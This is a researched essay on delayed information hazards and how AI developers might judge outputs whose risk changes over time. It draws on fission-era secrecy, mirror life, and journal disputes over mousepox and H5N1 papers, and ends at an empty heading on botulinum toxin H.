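# Judging AI outputs that may become dangerous as other knowledge accumulates

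## How can information become dangerous after it is produced?

Some true information is harmless when it first appears but becomes dangerous years later because other knowledge, tools or access have changed. This kind of danger is a delayed hazard. For example, a laboratory may publish a measurement that has no harmful use until another laboratory makes a discovery that can be combined with it. Or there may be a procedure that only a few rich institutes can carry out until the equipment becomes cheap. Nuclear physicists, biologists and cryptographers have dealt with this problem for decades, and it now also concerns companies that develop AI models. A model answers enormous numbers of questions, including some research questions that nobody has answered before, and its developer has to decide which answers to allow based on what people know at the time.

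### What counts as an information hazard

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information that could cause harm, or help someone cause it, spreads or might spread. Bostrom leaves falsehoods aside because the ways they cause harm are mostly obvious.

An information hazard exists before any harm occurs, and it may never lead to any. *What are information hazards?*, a post by the research group Convergence Analysis, says that a paper about a plausibly dangerous technology creates an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Calling information a hazard also doesn't mean that publishing it would do more harm than good. In the discussion under the post, a reader asked whether several ideas could be hazardous only as a whole. The post's author replied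 that some early nuclear physics research would probably have been almost purely beneficial without certain later findings, but did harm because of them. The author still preferred to call the early research an information hazard by itself, because there was a chance that the other findings would follow.

This way of speaking is more useful to a developer because it raises the question when the developer has to decide, while the later findings are still only possible. But almost any finding could combine with some future discovery, so the label would soon cover all of science. Convergence Analysis therefore asks for a specific reason to suspect harm, and considers it unhelpful to call all biological research an information hazard.

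Bostrom classifies information hazards by the form in which the information is conveyed and by the effect it has. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous without such detail, because a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. Sometimes a demonstration that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a particularly potent item among facts that are already public. This helps an adversary, who would otherwise have to search through countless ways of doing harm. According to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, each new citation of a hazardous detail also makes it a little easier for everyone to find, however harmless that citation looks on its own.

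Bostrom describes two further kinds of hazard in terms of their effects. An enemy hazard arises when an adversary obtains information and becomes stronger because of it. A development hazard arises when progress in a field increases what people in general can do, not just a particular adversary, with some bad consequences among the good ones. His example is the basic work in quantum and particle physics that laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. The example also shows that an idea's danger can depend on other knowledge, because the idea of a nuclear bomb is a hazard only alongside the physics and engineering needed to build one.

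### Dual use, know-how and the baseline

Most hazardous information is also useful. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines dual-use science as research and technology with beneficial applications, in healthcare or energy for example, that people could also misuse to cause harm. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, follows World Health Organization guidance and includes accidental misuse. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) doubt that anyone can clearly separate the dangerous part of biology from the rest. Even an account of how a common medicine works could help someone who wanted to defeat it, while an alarming result may prompt work on a defence.

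Written information is seldom enough without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, like a baker's sense of when dough is ready. Lewis and colleagues note that biologists rarely convey this knowledge in their papers, and that its absence may be an important barrier to misuse. They add that the barrier may not hold as science becomes more accessible.

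The marginal risk of an AI output is the risk it adds to a baseline, which is what people could do with the information and tools they already have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which a new model raises risk above what is already within reach, a concept it credits to Kapoor and colleagues. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead uses as its baseline the level of risk when nobody makes significant use of AI, and defines marginal risk as the added risk when every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. The two baselines can give different results for the same output. An answer that last year's models would also have given adds almost nothing to what is already within reach, but it may add a good deal compared with a world without AI.

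It is disputed whether the baseline should include what other people are about to publish. Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that a rival group will soon release the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, would exclude that consideration and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to take. Every group in a race can make the same excuse, and if all of them do, nobody holds back. The excuse may still be an accurate forecast of what one release will change. A developer therefore has to consider separately what an output adds and what rule it would be willing to see its competitors follow.

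### Pieces of a puzzle

Lewis and colleagues offer rules of thumb for spotting hazardous information before it spreads. To count as high-risk, a piece of information should add significantly to the harm people could already do with what is widely available. Many harmful projects need several pieces of information, and each piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown. The piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, because it saves a bad actor the most work. It may be a broadly useful innovation or the tacit knowledge behind a technique, not only an experimental result.

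Their other rules concern resources, time and uncertainty. Information that can substitute for something a malicious group lacks, such as money or equipment, may be especially hazardous. A reviewer should consider both how hazardous the information is now and whether the hazard is likely to rise or fall, for example because a technique is about to become much cheaper. Uncertainty about the degree of hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

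An abstract example with no subject matter makes the rules about pieces easier to see. Suppose that a group needs three pieces of information and fails if it lacks any one of them. Unaided, it would find them with independent chances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Its chance of finding all three is the product of these numbers, 0.001, or one in a thousand. (Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same rule for attacks in which every step has to succeed: the chance of the whole is the chances of the steps multiplied together.)

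If someone releases the hardest piece, the group has only two left to find, and its chance rises by 0.049, to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Releasing the middle piece instead would raise the chance by 0.009, and releasing the easiest would raise it by 0.001.

Next, suppose the middle piece becomes public before anyone decides whether to release the hardest one. If the hardest piece is not released, the group's chance is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Releasing it raises the chance to 0.5, an increase of 0.49. This is ten times the increase from releasing the same piece before the middle one was public. In both situations the release multiplies the group's chance by fifty, but the starting chance is higher once the middle piece is public.

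In general, if the group would find a piece unaided with chance *p*, releasing that piece raises the group's chance of getting every piece by (1 − *p*) times the product of the chances for all the other pieces. The increase is larger when the other pieces are easier to get, and smaller when the released piece was already easy to find.

This arithmetic illustrates the published heuristics and isn't suitable for scoring real outputs. The chances are invented, and there is no good way to estimate the chance of a discovery that nobody has made. A reviewer seldom knows how many pieces there are. The example also assumes that the chances of finding each piece are independent, which is doubtful because a group able to find one piece is probably better than average at finding the next. If so, the true baseline is higher than the product of the chances. Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem by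 defining the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. The example also leaves out the size of the harm, which can matter more than everything it includes.

### Four causes of change

A later discovery, the spread of tools and skill, the combination of separate outputs, or a new countermeasure can change how dangerous information is, even if the information stays the same.

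Information can become dangerous when a later discovery supplies a missing piece, as happens in the example when the middle piece becomes public. This case is the hardest to guard against because the people who make the later discovery may work in another field and not know that the earlier information exists. Bostrom points out that fields with dangerous applications draw on many others, and that a biological weapons programme, for example, would use data and techniques from virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry. Specialists reviewing an output in one of these fields would have to follow progress in all of them.

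Diffusion, the spread of knowledge, tools and skill to more people at lower cost, can make information dangerous without any new discovery. Bostrom describes how DNA synthesis machines were improving and becoming more widely available while the genomes of several extremely dangerous pathogens were already in the public domain. Lewis and colleagues use the same case to show why a reviewer should look at trends. A published genome becomes more dangerous once many laboratories can make long stretches of DNA to order, even though the sequence has not changed.

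Diffusion can raise or lower the marginal risk of an output. The output adds more risk if the other pieces become easier to get, and less if the output itself becomes easier to rediscover, even though the overall danger grows in both cases. In the example, if the group's chance of finding the hardest piece unaided rises from 0.02 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, its chance of success without any release rises from 0.001 to 0.025, while the amount a release adds falls from 0.049 to 0.025. A developer could then truthfully report that the marginal risk of its output had roughly halved, even though the group had become twenty-five times as likely to succeed without it.

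Aggregation, the combining of separately harmless pieces of information into something more revealing or dangerous, can happen even when every piece has already been published. The best evidence that such combinations go unnoticed comes from harmless medical research. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, looked for pairs of scientific literatures that bear on each other although neither cites the other. One set of articles shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C, but nobody has published the idea that A might affect C. For example, some articles reported that dietary fish oil can make blood less viscous, and others reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, a circulatory disorder. Swanson inferred in 1986 that fish oil might help these patients, and two years later medical researchers reported the first clinical trial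 showing a benefit. A similar search found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting results.

Over ten years the two researchers described seven such cases. They attribute the oversight to specialisation, because scientists keep up with their own small literature while the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of papers. Ten findings form 45 pairs, and a thousand findings form 499,500. Delayed recognition, the time between when information appears and when someone discovers what it implies, can therefore be long even when everything needed is public.

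It is less certain how far this applies to dangerous knowledge. Swanson and Smalheiser chose problems where a connection would be welcome and worth testing, and they concede that recognising a meaningful one takes a high level of expertise in the subject. Their software compared words in article titles, and a person had to judge the results. These obstacles would also have slowed a malicious searcher in 1996. Current AI models can read the articles themselves, so a developer has less reason to rely on those obstacles now.

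A countermeasure can make information less dangerous. Once users have installed a repair for a software flaw, a description of the flaw is of little use to an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that such repairs often take only weeks to write and reach many machines automatically, which is a large part of the case for publishing software flaws after giving the maker time to respond. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The researcher knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and owners would have had to change the locks one building at a time. Information about that weakness stays dangerous for as long as the old locks remain in use. Information about a defence can also be dangerous, since an attacker who knows how a detection system works may learn to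 evade it.

Much of what makes information dangerous after it is produced is outside its producer's control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) applies the same thinking to whole AI models that anyone can download. It estimates risk from a model's capability, the setting in which people use it, the likely attackers and society's resilience. Under this framework, a change of setting can significantly alter the risk even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

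### The same fact in different hands

Only something like a state can make practical use of knowing how to build a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Lewis and colleagues conclude more generally that a fact can be hazardous when a rogue state has it but harmless when a would-be terrorist does, because the terrorist lacks the money, time, equipment or tacit knowledge to use it.

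A release makes the most difference to actors who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". They ask whether a potential attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether the attacker can understand and apply it. The danger from a release therefore doesn't simply increase with ability. Likewise, in the three-piece example, a group certain to find the released piece unaided gains nothing from the release, and neither does a group with no chance of finding one of the other pieces.

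Who falls within the zone depends on the kind of knowledge. The zone includes very capable groups when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the insight, and it includes amateurs when the knowledge comes as a finished program that needs no skill to run. One publication can contain both kinds. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the scientific idea in an AI paper matters most to strong groups that fell just short of it, while the accompanying code matters most to weaker groups that could not have written it themselves. The zone also changes over time. As tools become cheaper and easier to use, it comes to include less skilled people who could previously do nothing with the information.

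What a developer should do depends partly on the mix of likely attackers. If the worry is a few highly sophisticated adversaries, Lewis and colleagues see little harm in sharing information that is easy to discover, because those adversaries probably have it already and defenders may benefit. Spreading even an easily found insight is risky if the worry is a large number of unsophisticated adversaries, since many of them would never have found it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, who are the hardest to influence anyway. Because the risk depends on who receives the information, one possible response is managed access, which means giving sensitive information only to vetted people under stated conditions.

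### Why a verdict needs a date

Computer security already separates the fixed qualities of a software flaw from those that change. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard method for rating such flaws. According to *CVSS V4.0*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), one group of CVSS measures covers qualities that stay constant over time and across users, another covers those that change over time, and a third covers the particular user's circumstances. A flaw can therefore keep its basic score while its overall rating varies over time and between companies.

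Some thresholds for AI models also include a date. Anterola and colleagues quote an OpenAI threshold based on whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021". Fixing the year makes it easier to see risk build up across releases, as the three-piece example shows. If a developer releases all three pieces over several years, from easiest to hardest, and measures each release against the baseline at the time, the easiest piece adds 0.001 to the chance of success, the middle one 0.018 and the hardest 0.98. The first two releases look minor, yet success is certain at the end only because of all three. With the original chance of 0.001 as the baseline, the release of the middle piece would already have shown a twentyfold increase.

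A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. It becomes outdated over the years, so comparisons with it count help that people can already get from many other places as a new model's contribution. A developer could reasonably keep both baselines, using the old one to measure how far the total has moved and the current one to measure what a refusal would still prevent. Readers can't interpret either figure well without knowing which baseline it uses.

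A risk verdict is easier to check later if it records the reviewer's assumptions as well as the date. Two reviewers working on the same day may know of different unpublished results, or make different assumptions about what a piece of equipment costs and who can operate it. A verdict of "low risk" gives a later reviewer nothing to check. But if the verdict is "adds little as of December 2026, on the assumption that no public method exists for the second step", a later reviewer knows to reassess the output if such a method is published.

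## How well have people foreseen which knowledge would become dangerous?

A reviewer who records the assumptions behind a verdict still has to guess which will fail and how soon. Scientists have made such guesses for about ninety years. Some recognised a danger long before it existed, while others published a crucial piece of knowledge without seeing how it could be used.

### Nuclear fission, 1933–1940

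The physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear explosives before anyone knew how to release nuclear energy. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. In 1933 Szilard realised that a chain reaction might be possible if a nucleus hit by one particle gave off two. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves.

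Szilard was right about the danger of a nuclear chain reaction but didn't yet know how one would come about. Leading British physicists thought it wouldn't work. They were right about the mechanisms he was then considering, but their objection didn't apply to mechanisms that nobody had thought of.

In January 1939, Szilard learned in New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Nobody knew yet whether each split released enough new neutrons to keep a reaction going. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely and answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

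On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter, which survives in the two men's correspondence, is much more tentative. Szilard warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", but he called the letter a precaution, said his colleagues had reached no definite conclusions, and promised to cable if they did. Later recollections can make a warning seem firmer than it was, so documents from the time are better evidence of what people foresaw.

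Weeks passed without a cable, and a letter that Fermi sent Joliot two days after Szilard's didn't mention secrecy, so the French group assumed that Szilard's idea had lapsed. In March it reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing but asked their journal to delay printing. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Several leading British and American physicists agreed to cooperate, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion.

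Joliot's group cabled back that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported related work in Washington. Szilard replied that this work concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot decided to publish. In the official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), Smyth instead attributes the decision to a letter that one journal received before all the Americans had joined the agreement. The cable is better evidence because it gives the group's reason at the time. In a later letter, Joliot accepted the principle of a pact but said it would have to include every laboratory likely to take up the subject. According to Weart, members of the group also remembered being motivated by a belief in open science, fear of losing credit and funding to rivals, and doubt that secrecy could keep Germany and the Soviet Union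 ignorant.

The physicists also thought a bomb was unlikely for many years, if it was possible at all. Weart considers them "entirely correct" about the kind of bomb they then imagined, which needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had seriously considered separating a substantial quantity of the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, and nobody had discovered plutonium. A careful reviewer in April 1939 would therefore have judged the danger remote. By the spring of 1940, unpublished work in Britain and America had overturned that judgement.

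The French group's next paper, published on 22 April 1939, estimated how many neutrons each fission releases and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

American physicists began to withhold results in 1940, while the United States was still neutral and its government left the matter to them. Szilard held back a paper he had written on reactors. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping a measurement of carbon secret, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, then asked him to do it. The Columbia group withheld the measurement, a single number that would have meant little to anyone outside the field. German scientists later got the same quantity wrong and abandoned carbon as a reactor material. Weart thinks that publication might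 conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Other physicists missed the significance of their own results that spring. Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element that could undergo fission. Weart says Turner did not realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard did, and persuaded him to delay publication. In June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published an experiment confirming the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not connected their work with fission, but readers as far away as Britain saw the connection at once and protested. The danger was obvious to people already looking for the missing pieces of a weapon, but McMillan and Abelson were studying new elements.

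The protests helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a voluntary system. Journal editors sent his committee papers that might be sensitive. The committee released the harmless ones and held the others to be published later with their original dates. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful at preventing publication. But TIME reported the censorship and noted that *The Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice, so an attentive foreign reader could have noticed that papers on a subject had stopped appearing.

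### Mirror life

Researchers recognised the danger of mirror life after they had started work on it but probably long before anyone could finish that work. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from one form of amino acid and their DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms.

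Chemists have made mirror proteins for decades, partly in the hope of longer-lasting drugs. The New York Times (2024) reported that several teams had taken steps towards a complete mirror cell. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who was involved in the work, called the idea "inherently incredibly cool".

Kevin Esvelt, who researches biotechnology risks at MIT, had at first thought only briefly about whether mirror cells could be dangerous. He took the question seriously once making them began to look possible, and raised it with biosecurity experts at the funder Open Philanthropy. They brought Adamala and other researchers in the field together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. One of the plant biologists, Jonathan Jones, said the discussion felt like science fiction at first. The group then spent weeks searching the literature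 for a reason to dismiss the danger and didn't find one. Its main concern was that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria.

In December 2024, 38 biologists published a warning about mirror bacteria and called for a ban on research that could lead to their creation. In the abstract of their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), they acknowledge that some researchers had begun working towards such an organism. Adamala and her colleagues gave up their own projects. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the signatories do not believe anyone is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria.

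The group reached its conclusion through reading and discussion, so much of the knowledge it needed must already have existed, spread across fields that people trying to build cells had little reason to follow. A reviewer trained only in synthetic chemistry could have kept up with every technical advance and still missed the danger.

It is not yet clear how accurate the warning was. The New York Times reported that scientists might be able to make all the necessary parts in ten to thirty years. Adamala told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that she could list what remained to be done. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Zhu and others think it is premature to call for a broad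 moratorium on early research. In March 2026, a United Nations scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that further progress could make it cheaper and simpler, according to BBC Science Focus.

Both may be right, because Zhu describes what scientists can do now and the board describes the trend. The practical dispute is over how early to stop, because mirror molecules have medical uses but are also the parts needed to build a mirror cell.

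The United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms about nineteen months after the warning, in its policy of 20 July 2026 on high-risk biology. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping everyone in the country from doing such work would require legislation. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

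### Researchers who never asked

Unlike Szilard and Esvelt, many researchers don't look for danger, including some who work with AI. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes one such case at a company that used a generative model to design medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on weapons-related risks asked the company to consider how someone might misuse its technology. The researchers wrote that they had never thought about this before, despite decades of work on computer-aided drug design. They had associated such concerns with laboratories that handle pathogens or toxic chemicals, whereas they worked on computers.

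That admission comes from only one company, but *Unmet Expectations*, the survey of life scientists, gives some idea of how common such inattention is. In January and February 2022 its researchers invited 347 people at one American university and received 183 responses. They kept 127, after discarding those from people who had rushed or failed attention checks. Each participant answered questions about only one kind of risk, which for 33 of them was information that others could misuse.

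The survey compared how often participants considered a risk with how often they thought a typical colleague should. For information risks, four of six faculty members met the standard they set for colleagues, but only four of 22 other researchers did. The most common answer among the other researchers was that they had never, or almost never, considered these risks in their own laboratory. Yet 93% of the participants asked about information risks felt at least slightly responsible for considering them. Only 7% had received any training on them, compared with 70% for laboratory accidents.

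Participants expected information risks to be easiest to address while designing a study, when researchers know least about what they will find, and hardest while writing it up. They rated the burden 2.4 out of 5 at the design stage and 3.3 at the writing stage.

These figures come from small groups at one university. Most participants worked with relatively harmless organisms, so those who never think about misuse may have nothing to worry about. The survey also measured how often people consider a risk, and people who consider it often may still judge it badly.

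### How far experts disagree

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), Greene, Alexanian and Palmer asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to judge real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. They collected the answers in 2021, using a form adapted from US government guidance. Between eight and eleven experts assessed each project.

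For two of the four projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their ratings varied as much as the students' did. The experts' estimates of the share of current synthetic biology that could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%. Two experts chosen at random agreed on only about five of eight possible precautions for the same project.

Whether a review committee hears an objection to a project can depend on who happens to sit on it. Greene and colleagues calculated how likely a committee is to include nobody who objects. Two of eight experts wanted to stop a crop-protection project. If a quarter of all experts share that view, the chance that a randomly chosen committee of five includes none of them is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. One of eight wanted to stop a project on making psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, more cheaply for medical research.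 Similarly, the chance that a committee would include nobody with that view is about 51%.

The experts gave another project, on pest control, an average risk rating of 1.6 out of 5, and none of them wanted to stop it. But the competition's organisers consider it a near miss, and they added new rules afterwards. The experts had not seen the organisers' original assessment.

Real reviewers may disagree less than this, because Greene and colleagues chose projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous, and their participants worked alone and couldn't question the project teams. But discussion wouldn't necessarily make a committee right. The researchers had no independent measure of how dangerous the projects were, so they couldn't say which experts had judged well. The spread still suggests that some ratings were wrong, because a project can't be both very low and high in risk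 by the same standard.

### Papers that lie unnoticed

Reviewers can also fail to foresee a danger because nobody yet has a reason to be interested in the result. Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little attention for years and then suddenly a great deal. Van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004) made the first extensive measurement of how often this happens and found that longer periods of neglect are much rarer.

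In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) examined 22 million papers from more than a century of natural and social science. They compared each paper's citations over time with a straight line from its publication to its peak year, so a long quiet period followed by a steep rise gave a high score. They found no sharp boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, and delayed recognition was not exceptional. Many of the papers that had gone unnoticed longest became important in a different discipline from the one they appeared in.

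Citations are evidence of how much attention a paper received, not of how dangerous it was. Specialists may know a paper well without citing it, and a paper can be cited for harmless reasons. Still, this evidence suggests that a review confined to a result's own field may overlook the people who will eventually find a use for it.

The link Swanson found between fish oil and Raynaud's disease had gone unnoticed, although every part of it was public. According to King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, AI systems can already search and process more information than any person can, and some now combine literature searches with generating hypotheses and planning experiments.

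Some direct evidence suggests that AI can shorten the time it takes to connect existing findings. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) reported that a Google system took two days to propose an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. A team in London had already reached the same explanation through years of experiments but had not yet published it. The comparison makes the system look better than it should, because the researchers chose the question and had already published some of the pieces. One success is also too little to estimate an average interval. But a developer would be unwise to assume that a connection will stay hidden for decades because earlier ones did.

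### Missing false alarms and misses

Fission and mirror life are well known because people came to believe the danger was serious. Cases chosen this way can show that early recognition is possible and that capable authors sometimes overlook what their work implies, but not how often either happens.

Studying only the findings that became dangerous can show how many of them reviewers warned about, but not how often the reviewers' warnings were right. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that reviewers examine 10,000 findings, ten of which eventually prove dangerous, and warn about eight of the ten. A historian who studies only those ten will conclude that the reviewers have good foresight, whether they also warned about eight harmless findings, which would make half of their warnings right, or about 792, which would make only 1% right.

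A historian who started from famous warnings instead of famous dangers would find some false alarms, such as the alarm, later withdrawn, over botulinum toxin H, but would miss the dangers that nobody warned about. Many false alarms probably left no record either, because a colleague talked the scientist out of the worry or the scientist quietly dropped the project.

Precautions can also remove the evidence needed to judge them. If opposition to mirror organisms stops anyone from ever making one, nobody will learn how dangerous it would have been. Secrecy has a similar effect, since a government that recognises a danger early may classify both the finding and its assessment.

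To estimate the missing rates, researchers would need to record judgements of results when they are produced, including a random sample of results judged harmless, and check them all years later. Even then, a few years without harm would not prove that a "harmless" judgement was right, because the knowledge that would make the result dangerous might still be undiscovered.

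## What happened when journals had to judge hazardous biology papers?

Disputes over biology papers have left unusually good records of how people judge hazardous findings. Editors have to accept, change or refuse a paper, and authors, officials and critics often argue about the decision in public. The best-known disputes concern a mousepox virus, two bird flu studies and a botulinum toxin. The toxin is the only case in which later experiments settled how dangerous the finding was.

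### Mousepox, 2001

Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox isn't dangerous to people, but it is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might be able to make a smallpox virus that vaccines couldn't stop.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had told the project's two review committees in advance that the work might produce a virus lethal to the mice. They thought this unlikely because such mice had resisted mousepox in earlier tests. Neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment. Four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus. Lewis and colleagues report that another group at the same institution thought the researchers could have predicted the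 result and should never have attempted the work.

If those critics were right, they had a strong argument against doing the experiment but a weaker one against publishing it. A capable attacker who had read the earlier papers could have made the same prediction, so the new paper would have given that attacker less new information, although it did confirm the prediction by experiment.

Before publishing, the researchers consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, who thought it better to publish the information than to suppress it. The head of their research agency also asked the Australian government, which had no objection because the work didn't violate the treaty against biological weapons. But that treaty prohibits making and stockpiling weapons, so a study can comply with it and still help someone else build one. Lewis and colleagues say the government also reasoned that,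 without a warning, another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus and not realise how dangerous the result could be.

Some experts thought the paper had helped by showing that vaccines alone would not be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Others thought that information about how to manipulate smallpox could only endanger people. Lewis and colleagues consider the paper a large part of what a motivated attacker would need to know, and say that arguments for disclosure must be stronger when the worst case threatens civilisation.

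The authors and editors were also poorly placed to judge who might use the result. Holtcamp notes in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that they had no access to classified information about smallpox proliferation, so they couldn't tell whether any hostile group already had the virus, which mattered most.

The paper might have attracted little notice outside virology if one of the researchers had not mentioned it to *New Scientist* in an interview about something else. The magazine timed an article for the paper's publication. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his co-author thought the article sensationalised the link to biological weapons. Press interest revived after the anthrax letters of October 2001. The work on new drugs, which was the main benefit claimed for publishing, is easy to see. Any help the paper gave to an attacker might leave no public trace, so the record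 can't show whether publication was the right decision.

### H5N1 influenza, 2011–12

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and almost never spreads between them. By 2018 it had killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, although the true death rate may be lower because mild cases often go unrecorded. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, told a conference that his team had made a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different approach. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

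White House security staff raised concerns about the manuscripts. The US health department then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals agreed, although *Science* wanted a written government plan for giving the details to scientists who needed them.

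In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization (WHO) and called for full publication. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) attributes the change mainly to new information. The authors had clarified their results and presented unpublished data, and the majority now thought that none of the viruses in the papers was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence from the field also suggested that the findings could help health officials monitor wild strains. The six dissenters concluded from the same Fouchier manuscript that its viruses spread through the air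 and seemed as harmful as the original strain. They also doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the findings soon. The members disagreed about both what the experiments had shown and how much risk to accept.

The available choices had also changed. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that officials "found out they couldn't make redaction work", because no agency was willing to pass the details to people who needed them and there was no good international system for sharing them. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, add that export controls and other factors left a choice between publishing all of the methods and results and publishing none. A member who still preferred the December compromise could no longer vote for it, so the March vote doesn't show that twelve members had come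 to think the details harmless.

One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) replied that it had aimed for the most rigorous review possible. CIDRAP, the research centre that Osterholm directed, reported both statements in its news service's article *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). The two H5N1 papers came out later that year, Fouchier's after a dispute with the Dutch government over whether he needed an export permit.

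The board said it supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant risk in the near term, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. A delayed hazard could easily pass the near-term test, because nobody can misuse the information directly at the time of review. Reviewers could still restrict publication because of the scale of the possible harm, but only if they foresaw it.

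The board also said the papers would need further consideration if the authors added information that would let someone build a virus with both properties. That condition applied to additions to the manuscripts, but a later reviewer could also use it to decide which new discoveries should prompt another review.

Six years after the votes, Lewis and colleagues judged that the arguments for and against publication remained largely unresolved, and a few more years without misuse wouldn't settle them.

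### Botulinum toxin H, 2013

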